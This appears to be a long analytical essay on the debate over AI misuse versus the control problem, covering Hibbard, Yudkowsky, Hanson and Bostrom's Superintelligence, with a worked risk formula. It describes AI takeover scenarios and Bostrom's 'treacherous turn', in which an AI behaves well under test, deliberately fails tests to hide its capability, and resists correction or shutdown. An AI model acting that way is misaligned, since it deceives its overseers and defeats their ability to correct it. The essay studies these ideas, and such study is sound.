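In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison accused the Singularity Institute of neglecting politics. He thought Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong people. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. In his view, the corporations and governments that owned those computers would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would build AIs to seek profit, and governments would build them to seek political and military power.

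Yudkowsky had expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard replied that wealthy organisations could hire those researchers, buy their work or take it. He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, so a company could interpret them to suit itself. He wanted a public movement strong enough to get governments to regulate AI, much as they already regulated cars and household chemicals, with an agency to monitor its development.

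In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) answered the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI the values they chose could also give it values that fairly represented humanity. He found it hard to believe that someone who understood morality deeply enough to do this would use that understanding for anything as "small and mean" as profit or military power. Anyone without that understanding would fail, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". He concluded that people fighting over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

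The second half of this reply, about people who lack the understanding, is the control problem applied to greedy owners. It is stronger than the first half, which depends on the doubtful claim that people who fully understand morality will act on it. Somebody can know exactly what others would consider fair and still prefer an unfair advantage. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not for sale at any price, but that is little evidence about the researchers a large company or an army might employ.

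Hibbard was not persuaded, and in a further message he denied having said that safe AI would be easy to build. He wrote that AIs designed to maximise profit might empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and that AIs designed for military victory might kill a lot of people. He proposed starting an AI with simple measures of human happiness as its values and letting it develop those values as it learned. Yudkowsky later argued that this would destroy the world, so each man accused the other of overlooking the main danger.

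The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose comment appears in Hibbard's message of 26 May 2003, traced the dispute to a disagreement about how fast AI would progress. Some participants thought it reasonably likely that one system would improve itself very rapidly after a radical new insight, while others expected AI to approach human level gradually. If one AI suddenly becomes too capable for anyone to control, its owner's plans soon become irrelevant, whereas if many AIs improve slowly, their owners can use them for years to gain money and power. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he did not worry about powerful organisations' programs unless they could improve themselves rapidly, and that he might write the rest off as "ordinary politics".

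Yudkowsky also challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had compared such rules to a law requiring modular code. Programmers who don't understand modularity can be made to write code that looks modular, but it probably won't be. Hibbard answered that he based his case on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and he later supplied a draft. He did not think the institute ever addressed his main complaint. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) wrote that Yudkowsky's next theory of Friendliness was better defined but still neglected the politics leading up to superintelligence.

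Hibbard's forecast about ownership has proved more accurate than the lone-hacker scenario. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s have come from companies that can spend billions of dollars on computing, although this does not show whose values a superintelligence would follow.

### Systems built to obey

Yudkowsky's distinction between tools and minds combines two properties. To refuse to take part in a crime, a system has to understand what it is being asked to do and care about something besides obeying. A Friendly AI would have both properties, while a toaster oven has neither. But engineers might also build a system that understands its orders and obeys them regardless, so that it would help make a biological weapon even though it knew what the weapon was for.

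Solving Friendliness would therefore prevent misuse largely because Yudkowsky's idea of Friendliness included the ability to refuse. If makers who intended harm solved only the control problem, their AI would carry out that harm.

Some companies have a commercial reason to prefer obedient AI. Yudkowsky noted that a company might not want a tool-level AI to have a very wary conscience, because it would not want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. This did not alarm him in 2001, because he thought no commercial system was then likely to threaten humanity. But as these systems become more capable, an obedient one can help a malicious customer do more harm.

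A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that making a superintelligence obedient is as hard as making it Friendly. An order such as "make me rich" doesn't say which methods are acceptable, so the system would need to grasp a great deal of human judgment to carry it out as the owner would wish. Anyone able to build such a system could perhaps build a Friendly AI as well, but might not choose to. The reply is also weaker for less capable systems, because their owners can check the results and correct misunderstandings as they go.

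An AI that can reject its programmers' bad orders might also reject a good one, such as an order to change its goals. Yudkowsky's design tries to prevent this by leaving the AI uncertain about its goals and having it treat its programmers' statements as evidence of what Friendliness requires, which would give a young AI a reason to accept correction. But a superintelligence could predict everything its programmers might say, so their statements would give it almost no new evidence. It would follow an instruction only if they would have had valid reasons for giving it. If the design contained a mistake that the AI did not recognise as one, its programmers might no longer be able to fix it.

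In his 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky accepted a limited form of obedience. He did not think a young Friendly AI should act in the real world, but if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, "maybe with its own humane veto", since the programmer would understand the world better than it did. While the AI was young, the veto would be its only protection against a malicious programmer, and Yudkowsky was not certain that the AI should have one.

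## Yudkowsky in 2004 and 2008: terrorists would face the control problem too

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) set out the theory of Friendliness that Hibbard criticised in 2005. He described what he wanted a superintelligent AI to do if somebody learned how to build one safely. People occasionally asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, and he replied in the paper that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an.

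Yudkowsky added, sarcastically, that this was much more worrying than tiny smiley faces, which he expected from a kindly programmer who trained an AI to make people smile. Everyone would be dead in both cases. His one-paragraph answer contains the main reason the founding writers gave for treating misuse as secondary, which is that a terrorist who builds a superintelligence has to solve the control problem like anybody else. MIRI was still making much the same argument in 2025.

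### Tiny copies of the Qur'an

Yudkowsky thought the makers of a Friendly AI had to solve three problems. The first was keeping the AI's goal stable while it rewrote its own program, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. The second, choosing something good for it to do, was harder. The third and hardest was finding a way to specify goals that did not automatically wipe out humanity.

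He gave the example of an AI whose users press a reward button whenever the AI pleases them. A superintelligent version might bypass the users and fill the solar system with hardware for storing an ever larger reward total.

The copies of the Qur'an are the same kind of failure. The terrorists presumably want a world of living Muslims who read the book and obey it. The goal they manage to write into the AI, perhaps a measure of how widely the Qur'an has spread, is only a rough substitute for that. The AI can score highest by turning everything, including the Muslims, into copies of the book.

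Yudkowsky wrote that until somebody solves the control problem, the intentions of anyone trying to build superintelligence are "irrelevant to the outcome". He argued that a terrorist and a careless researcher would both lose control of what they built and kill everyone. Only who built it first would then matter, and he thought academic and corporate researchers were far more likely to do so than terrorists. He said he would worry about terrorists once he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned young university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital.

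His other reason was psychological. He thought people had evolved to live in tribes of about two hundred, so screaming about politics still feels to them like making progress, and a question about al-Qaeda gives them an excuse to do it. On SL4, a mailing list for discussing such ideas, he charged people for speculating about what his proposed AI would decide, but not for pointing out problems with the theory. The price ranged from a $10 donation to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours of argument to $1,000 for a permanent pass.

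These reasons are not equally strong. A subject can be both distracting and important, so the point about politics is no evidence that terrorists are a small danger. The forecast about who would lead has held up well, but it concerns only who builds AI. The argument depends mostly on the claim about goals, which holds only if nobody can control a superintelligence. In that case its builders' motives hardly matter, but Yudkowsky was working to make control possible.

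Yudkowsky knew that motives would matter again if he succeeded. He compared people who argued about what a superintelligence should do to revolutionaries who plan the victory party before the battle. But he observed that most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc because the winners fail at being nice. He thought failure at this last step was rarer than technical failure only because a project has to get everything else right first.

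### Terrorists who succeed

Yudkowsky then supposed that the al-Qaeda programmers were brilliant enough to solve the technical problems. They would still want to reduce Israel and the United States to ash, but he did not think humanity would automatically be lost. To get that far, they would have to be careful people who double-checked their work and feared their own mistakes. He asked readers to imagine that they also feared moral mistakes. They would think of themselves as good and would hate to ruin the future of Islam.

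One of the programmers proposes a thought experiment in which an atheist American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and the programmers may give him one piece of advice to stop him from ruining Islam's future. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice he would accept. The best way to persuade him is to show that he would want them to follow the same advice. Yudkowsky asked himself what he would tell terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely did not want to get it wrong, and said he would follow that advice himself.

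Yudkowsky advised building an AI that acts on humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where these wishes agree and otherwise leave options open.

Yudkowsky explained extrapolation with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants in the extrapolated sense.

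Since the terrorists could not persuade Yudkowsky to include only Muslims in the extrapolation, they would advise him to include the whole world. They might expect that anyone who knew more and thought longer would accept Islam. Yudkowsky could expect a very different result and still agree with them on the procedure.

### Nothing to fight over

An explicit aim of Yudkowsky's design was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting goals. If its builders wrote in their own values, anyone with different values would have a reason to stop them, steal the project or build a rival first. He therefore kept his 2001 rule that the programmers' own views should carry no special weight. If the extrapolation covers all of humanity, nobody should gain a larger share of the result by seizing the project, as long as they keep the design.

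Yudkowsky's example of a person who would not keep it is Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he own the world. Yudkowsky invited readers to advise him on whether to listen to Dennis, but said he would delete their own names from the advice before reading it, so nobody could recommend themselves as ruler of the world. He thought even a completely selfish person in this position would tell him to ignore people like Dennis.

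This is a reasonable way to choose a rule, but it does not stop Dennis from building an AI. When Yudkowsky asked whether rival projects would have anything to fight over, he excluded every project run by a Dennis and every project too incautious to suspect it might be wrong. He wrote that he did not know the answer even for the remaining projects, but he thought they could agree not to care as long as none of them knew.

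Yudkowsky's argument about imaginary terrorists has a similar weakness. Plausibly, only careful people could solve the control problem, but someone can be extremely careful about code and have no doubts about their cause. Yudkowsky openly assumed that people who could solve the problem would also be morally cautious. Without that assumption, the only protection he offers against a competent, malicious builder is that such people are rare and unlikely to build AI first.

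Yudkowsky did not promise that humanity's extrapolated wishes would be kind. He considered it a real possibility that only 20 per cent of people would turn out to care about niceness. The other 80 per cent might then let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He still would not let the programmers write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he saw that as a way of taking over the world. They could switch the AI off before its final launch, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but they could not steer the outcome themselves.

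He also said that he might scrap the whole theory in 2005, but he kept the rule against builders writing their favourite values into an AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, repeated that the "good guys" do not give an AI a set of things they happen to approve of, such as libertarianism or socialism, and called this the first, middle and last thing he said about Friendly AI.

### Destruction by mistake

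In June 2006, Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky wrote little about terrorists in these chapters. He developed the point he had made to Hibbard in 2003, that people are more likely to destroy the world by accident than on purpose.

Yudkowsky (2006) added in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* that even greedy corporations and meddling governments need the world to survive so they can make profits and give orders.

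In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky wrote that few people would push a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe, but he was alarmed that people might push it while confident that it did something else.

The weakness of this argument is that a few attackers may be enough. If one person in a million would push the button, a group of a thousand people with access to it would probably include no such person, but a group of 8 billion would include 8,000. Joy feared this spread of access. But wider access also produces more mistakes, and there are surely many more careless people than people who want to end the world. The argument is strongest for a technology that is as deadly in careless hands as in malicious ones, as Yudkowsky believed superintelligence would be. It is much weaker for a virus, because a careless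 laboratory may never have an accident, while an attacker would choose the worst strain and release it in the worst place.

### Imagining a loyal machine

Yudkowsky wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He blamed this partly on anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human qualities in nonhuman things.

People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because humans are built very much alike. Yudkowsky explained this similarity by evolution. If a complex trait needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex traits only from genes that nearly everyone already has, so the whole species ends up sharing those traits. Everyone can get angry, for example, though some people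 get angry more easily than others. An AI need not share any of these traits, and two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

In a 1996 study that Yudkowsky described, the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still tended to give the computer human limits, though less strongly than another group did with stories about God.

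In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky criticized programmers who wanted to give an AI ten commandments. They pictured how the commandments would affect an attentive human student, and forgot how much the student already shared with them. He estimated that people have hundreds of separate drives, so even if the commandments somehow conveyed ten of them, the AI would disregard all the others. Somebody who imagines a terrorist's AI as a kind of recruit makes the same mistake. A human recruit ordered to spread the faith already understands that there must be people left to believe it.

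Language models have weakened this example, because they learn from human writing and pick up much that people leave unstated. A model asked to spread a religion would know that the religion needs believers. But a model can know what people mean without having that as its goal, and the argument about superintelligence is about the system's goals.

Yudkowsky did not think prediction was hopeless. He argued that a civil engineer can design a bridge that will hold a 30-ton lorry, with a margin for error, without being able to say whether any arbitrary heap of steel would. He compared early AI researchers to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but not why their recipe should produce it. In his view, researchers who knew they could not build a friendly AI might do no harm, and the dangerous ones were those who had put together a working program without understanding it and believed it would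 be friendly.

### Technical and philosophical failure

The same chapter divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its makers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the makers try to build the wrong thing, so humanity would not benefit even if it worked.

To illustrate technical failure, Yudkowsky told a well-known story about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but was useless on others. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report, and the story may never have happened, but he thought real networks often failed in this way.

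Yudkowsky's example from AI research was Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to value human happiness, using signs such as smiles. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. This is a fair correction about the tanks, but the danger remains because any learning method needs some signal to learn from, and a powerful enough system may find a way to produce the signal without the happiness. Yudkowsky replied that once the AI was superintelligent, a vast number of tiny smiley faces would far outweigh its makers' frantic frowns.

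His example of philosophical failure was the early communists, who he wrote were mostly idealists and had no Soviet Union to warn them. He concluded that people who cause enormous catastrophes need not be evil or even unusually stupid. Anyone who blames every tragedy on evil or unusual stupidity will correctly see neither in themselves and decide that they could not cause a catastrophe. A preoccupation with terrorists is therefore worse than a waste of time, because it can reassure well-meaning researchers, who in his view were the people most likely to destroy the world.

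A malicious builder who succeeds fits neither category, because the AI works and does what the builder wanted. But a malicious plan, like a misguided philosophy, can only be carried out if the engineering works. In 2004, Yudkowsky had mentioned Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all harm and take away their freedom. He thought a "meddling dabbler" was unlikely to produce such an outcome, because anyone foolish enough to choose that goal would probably also botch the engineering and kill everyone. He would presumably have expected the same of most would-be tyrants.

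### Hanson's "Bad Guy Bias"

Yudkowsky also had experimental reasons for distrusting vivid stories about villains. In one study he cited, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance, and the groups asked about narrower coverage offered more. The average offer was $17.19 among those asked about the flight home, $13.90 among those asked about the flights in both directions, and $7.44 among those asked about the entire trip.

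Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though it cannot make the story more likely. Yudkowsky thought people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war with China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from anywhere, even though the defence would be more useful. Likewise, an AI that escapes from al-Qaeda's programmers is one case of an AI that escapes from its programmers, so the first cannot be more probable than the second.

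This does not establish the probability of an attack using an obedient AI, which is a different event. Yudkowsky's warning also applies to his own side, since a detailed story about an AI taking over the world can seem more plausible than it should.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a related bias in December 2008, during a long public debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. *The Bad Guy Bias* (Hanson, 2008) quoted the journalist Shankar Vedantam on evidence that people find a tragedy worse when a human being caused it. Nations accordingly spend far more attention and money on killers than on causes of death that take more lives. Hanson added only that the same bias should lead people thinking about the future to worry more about evil alien intent than about unintentional catastrophe.

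Hanson's post supports Yudkowsky's complaint that terrorists attract too much attention, but Hanson was not writing about people who misuse AI. He did not call them a small danger or estimate the size of any danger, and a danger that people exaggerate may still be the largest one. His phrase about alien intent fits a hostile machine at least as well as a terrorist, so the post can equally be read as a warning to people who fear AI because they imagine it will hate them. Yudkowsky's superintelligence is indifferent to humans, and Hanson expected people to neglect the sort of catastrophe it could cause without its makers intending it.

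### How bad builders would have to be

Yudkowsky's answer about al-Qaeda can be illustrated with simple arithmetic, though the formula and numbers here are not his. Suppose one project builds the first superintelligence. Let *a* be the chance that its builders can make the system pursue the goal they choose, and *m* the chance that they deliberately choose a catastrophic one.

Misuse then causes a catastrophe with probability *a* × *m*, because the builders must both want something terrible and get it. Control failure causes one with probability 1 − *a*, whatever the builders wanted. Misuse is the larger danger only if *a* × *m* is greater than 1 − *a*, that is, if *m* is greater than (1 − *a*)/*a*.

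| Chance that builders can control the system (*a*) | Chance of a catastrophic goal (*m*) above which misuse is the larger danger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

When *a*, the chance that a project can control its AI, is one half or less, control failure is at least as large a danger as misuse, even if every project has a catastrophic aim. When *a* is 0.9, misuse is the larger danger if more than about one project in nine has such an aim, and when *a* is 0.99, the threshold falls to about one in a hundred. Two people can therefore agree on how many projects have catastrophic aims and still rank the dangers differently, because one of them thinks control is nearly solved.

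Progress on control also makes misuse a larger share of the danger. Suppose *m* is 0.3. If *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the risk from misuse rises from 3 to 27 per cent, while the risk from control failure falls from 90 to 10 per cent. Misuse becomes the larger danger, but the total risk falls from 93 to 37 per cent. On these assumptions, control research is worth doing even if some of the people it helps are murderous.

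### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula treats every loss of control as a catastrophe. If only a fraction *c* of them are, misuse is the larger danger when *m* is greater than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. With *a* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.2, the threshold for *m* is 0.2, so misuse can easily be the larger danger at a level of control where the formula had seemed to rule that out.

For a weak system, *c* may be close to zero, because its operators can switch it off if it misbehaves, and an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. The same system might still give useful help with a biological weapon. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. The al-Qaeda answer concerns the highest level, and it is no reason to rank misuse second at the lower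 ones.

Hanson doubted that any one system would get so far ahead that losing control of it would be fatal. In his *Jane Street Debate* with Yudkowsky (2011), he compared Yudkowsky's picture of an AI in a basement outgrowing the world to a James Bond villain who invents a whole arsenal on a private island. He said Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of being right and was glad that somebody was working on it. If Hanson is correct, *c* is low and the owners' intentions matter more. His argument also counts against terrorists building a superintelligence of their own, since they too would be a small group working in isolation.

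Control can also be partial. A system might reliably do jobs whose results its user can check, such as designing a toxin, and still be impossible to trust with running a country. An attacker may need only the toxin. The formula uses the same value of *a* for both jobs, although the attacker is much more likely to succeed than someone who wants to use the system to rule a country.

The al-Qaeda of Yudkowsky's example would regard a solar system full of books as a disaster, because it would contain no Muslims, but a cult that wanted human extinction would not mind losing control. Suppose such a cult has a 10 per cent chance of building the first superintelligence, well-meaning people build it otherwise, and *a*, the chance that the builder can control it, is 0.2. The formula gives a misuse risk of only 2 per cent, but the figure should be 10 per cent, because the cult would cause extinction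 whether or not it kept control. The risk from well-meaning builders failing to control it is still 72 per cent.

The 2 per cent measures how much the cult's malice adds to the risk of extinction. Well-meaning people in the cult's place would still lose control in four cases out of five, so the risk would fall by only two percentage points. Keeping a superintelligence away from the worst people gives little protection when hardly anyone can control it, but becomes nearly the whole problem when almost anyone can.

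People asked Yudkowsky about terrorists who write an AI. The largest gap in that question is that terrorists could also steal one, or pay to use one, after somebody else had done the hard work of making it obedient. They would then have no control problem left to solve. A Friendly AI was supposed to refuse such people, but a merely obedient one would not. Bostrom later treated conflict between an AI's builders and the people who pay for it as a separate problem from controlling the AI.

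## Superintelligence (2014): human conflict as a second problem

In 2002, Bostrom placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the likely causes of sudden extinction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book devoted to the subject, he argued that creating a superintelligence could easily lead to human extinction unless people made a special effort to prevent it. His argument does not require anyone to misuse the machine. He discusses people who seek power or fight over it mostly in the later chapters, often because they make the control problem harder to solve.

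Bostrom held these views tentatively. He warned in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in a note that he didn't know which ones.

### How the builder's wishes drop out

Bostrom described the speed of an intelligence explosion with a simple equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is a system's intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve. At first, human programmers supply nearly all the effort. The system reaches what Bostrom called the crossover when it begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

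In one of Bostrom's illustrations, constant human effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months, because each improvement makes the next one easier. As the system approaches the crossover, it adds its own growing effort. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. By then, people supply only about a thousandth of the effort. Bostrom did not offer these figures as a forecast. If improvement became harder as the system advanced, its makers would matter for longer.

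Rapid growth in an AI's capabilities could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union had competed to develop, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight. The second country trailed the first by between about one month and five years. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks would therefore probably finish before any rival had started.

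Slower growth might also be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, it would finish three months before its closest rival reached the crossover.

The winner's goals would then shape the future, but they might not be the goals its builders intended. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. He thought it would be much easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. Builders could therefore produce a machine that shared none of their intentions, whether those were good or bad.

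Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis makes the exact goal matter less. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that survives, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its own thinking and technology, and acquires more resources. A machine calculating pi would therefore have reasons to get rid of people, since they might interfere with it and their bodies contain atoms it could use. A dictator's machine whose goal had come out slightly wrong would have the same reasons, and it would have no reason to spare the dictator.

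Bostrom argued that builders could not rely on tests in a sealed environment to reveal an AI's bad goals. A sufficiently intelligent AI with such goals would behave well for as long as people could still stop it, because good behaviour would get it released. It might even fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it had become. Bostrom called the change in its behaviour once people could no longer stop it the "treacherous turn".

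The change need not be planned long in advance. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it gives helpful answers and earns money. Once it is clever enough, it realises that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. The outcome would be the same whether the sponsor was a philanthropist or a warlord.

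John Danaher, who wrote a series of commentaries on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thought claims about the treacherous turn had "significant epistemic costs". If safe and dangerous machines behave equally well in tests, the tests can neither show that a machine is safe nor support Bostrom's fears. The case for those fears then depends on the reasoning about goals.

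*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, derives the danger of extinction from three premises, none of which concerns a malicious user: that a superintelligence could take control of the Earth's resources, that intelligence does not determine goals, and that resources are useful for most goals.

### Why people might not take over the world

Bostrom also thought people were less likely than a machine to exploit an overwhelming lead. His historical example was the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated threatening or launching a first strike to preserve that monopoly. The US government instead proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, and Stalin refused.

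People usually value each extra gain less than the one before, so few would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion either, but an AI might accept such bets.

Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 can exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 can exclude the other 15. Everyone in the original group therefore has a reason to uphold the rules. An AI that acts as a single agent has no factions that could turn on one another in this way.

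These restraints apply to people who need other people's help. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might not need 60 conspirators, or even 20, because the machine could do the work of generals, engineers and police. Bostrom noted that a country able to disarm every other country without killing anyone would find a first strike much more tempting. His comparison is therefore good evidence that an independent machine would be more ruthless than an ordinary government, but it is weak evidence about a government that commands a superintelligence.

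### Two agency problems

Economists use the term "principal–agent problem" when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who may have different interests. In an IEET commentary on Bostrom's ninth chapter, Danaher gives the example of a busy person who hires somebody to find a house. The agent wants the fee and won't have to live there, so they may view too few houses and lie about it.

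Bostrom thought the sponsor of a superintelligence project would face two such problems. The first is that the scientists and programmers might not act in the interest of the sponsor, who could be one rich individual or the whole of humanity. An engineer might, for instance, secretly change the AI's goals. This problem arises mainly during development, and employers already have ways of dealing with it, such as background checks, software that records every change to the code, and independent auditors.

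The project also has to ensure that the finished machine will not harm the project's interests. Bostrom called this the control problem and thought it needed new techniques. An employer can judge people partly by their past conduct, but a superintelligence's good record is unreliable because of the treacherous turn. The makers have to solve the problem before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could stop them from correcting a mistake.

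Bostrom took the danger of disloyal staff seriously. Precautions against it cost money, slow the work and discourage independent thought, so a project in a close race might skimp on them. He wrote that the result could be catastrophic.

But both problems concern whether the sponsor gets what the sponsor wants. A sponsor with loyal engineers and an obedient machine has solved both, even if the sponsor wants to enslave everyone else. That outcome might be far worse for the rest of humanity than a project ruined by a disloyal engineer. Management techniques designed to protect the sponsor would not help prevent it, and might make the sponsor harder to stop.

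### The dangers of a machine that obeys

Bostrom discussed that danger when he compared designs for a superintelligence. An "oracle" answers questions. A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A "sovereign" acts on its own to pursue broad, long-term aims.

Bostrom considered the oracle safest and the sovereign least safe, judging only by how easily people could control them. People can isolate an oracle from the outside world and check some of its answers. A genie needs enough freedom to carry out its orders. A sovereign needs even more, and people can't count on being able to stop it later.

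Bostrom saw the risk of misuse as a reason to reconsider that order. He wrote that even an oracle that worked as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and that the operator might have no right to such power or might not use it for the common good. A genie would give its owner the same kind of power more directly. A sovereign could in principle avoid giving any person or group special influence, and could resist any later attempt to corrupt its aims.

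The design that is easiest to control is therefore also easy for a bad owner to exploit, while a sovereign, like Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, might reject a needed correction. Bostrom suggested a partial remedy, an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that its answer would be catastrophic, though its makers would have to specify what counts as catastrophic.

### Whose values, and who gets a share

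A sovereign's makers still have to choose its aims. One option Bostrom considered was coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky had hoped would leave people nothing to fight over. Bostrom thought it would reduce the motive for conflict but not remove it, because a selfish group could increase its share by excluding other people from the calculation.

Bostrom expected such a group to find excuses. It might argue that whoever paid for the machine deserved to own the results. He thought this was probably false, because the project would have endangered everyone else, and only a share of the benefits could adequately compensate them. The group might also argue that much of humanity was too wicked to include. He replied that the people most eager to exclude others might well be unusually wicked themselves.

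Groups that agreed about values could still fight over engineering. Each might believe its rival's machine would not work as claimed and try to prevent the launch. In that case, the control problem would cause the human conflict.

A race between two countries to build the first superintelligence could also lead to conflict. The country falling behind might attack its rival's project, and the leader, expecting this, might strike first. Bostrom nevertheless thought that most of the expected harm from competition would come from reduced precautions, a danger he and his colleagues also examined in a formal model. Rival projects would spend less on safety and be less willing to share ideas about control.

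Bostrom therefore favoured broad collaboration, which would also spread the benefits. He argued that even selfish people should want this. The observable universe seems to contain more than one empty galaxy for every living person, and most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He admitted that the argument is weaker for people who care about being richer than everyone else.

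Bostrom proposed the "common good principle", a moral rule that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit everyone and only in line with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply it by promising to share any annual profit above a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars, equally among all people. This promise would cost almost nothing at first, because hardly any company expects to reach the limit. He wanted people to adopt the principle early, before anyone knew who would win the race to superintelligence, and hoped governments would later put it into laws and treaties.

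A voluntary promise is most useful for reassuring decent competitors. It does little to restrain someone who wants to rule the world, or a company that has become too powerful for any court to punish. Bostrom acknowledged that the promise's value would depend on how much people could trust it, and that someone would eventually have to turn the principle into specific, verifiable requirements.

### Why Bostrom put misuse second

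Bostrom did not argue that misuse was improbable. He gave no probability for it in these chapters, and he thought a powerful state might try to acquire foreign AI projects by theft, kidnapping, bribery or conquest. He also did not treat misuse as necessarily less severe than loss of control. The owner of an obedient superintelligence could gain as decisive an advantage as an uncontrolled machine could, and a permanent tyranny could also count as an existential catastrophe under his definition.

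Bostrom ranked misuse second mainly because it was less novel and because the question of how to use a superintelligence arises only if someone can control it. Discussing cooperation after an intelligence explosion, he wrote that without a solution to the control problem "it may scarcely matter how much collaboration there is".

Bostrom also cared about where a few more people could make a difference. He considered world peace highly desirable, but so many people had already worked on it, against such great obstacles, that a few more would probably change little. Careful thinking about superintelligence had received far less attention.

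In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, Martin Ford asked Bostrom to explain the control problem in plain language. Bostrom answered that people can misuse other technologies too, but that with very advanced AI "the technology could misuse itself, as it were". The rest of his answer makes clear that the phrase is a metaphor for misalignment. He was explaining what is distinctive about AI, and did not say that human misuse would be rarer or less harmful.

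Ford objected that talk of what "we" want ignores cultural differences, and that it might matter a great deal who built the first such machine. Bostrom replied that people had to solve the technical problem before they would have "the opportunity to squabble over whose values" should guide the machine. When Ford asked about China, Bostrom said that the builders' culture might matter less than how competent they were and whether they had time to be careful.

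Like Yudkowsky's answer about terrorists, this one is persuasive only while control is likely to fail. Bostrom told Ford that solving the technical problem was only part of the challenge, and that people would also have to find a way to use AI peacefully and for everyone's benefit. His slides for an earlier talk (Bostrom, 2017) had already listed both scalable control and the "AI governance problem" as problems to solve. By 2018, his institute had a research group for each.

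### Yampolskiy and the machine built to do harm

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) doubted that control would be so hard. He accepted that people could do little against a superintelligence that had decided to kill them, but saw no good reason to expect AI research to produce one. He thought control methods would come from progress in AI itself, much as longer-lasting car batteries come from ordinary work on batteries.

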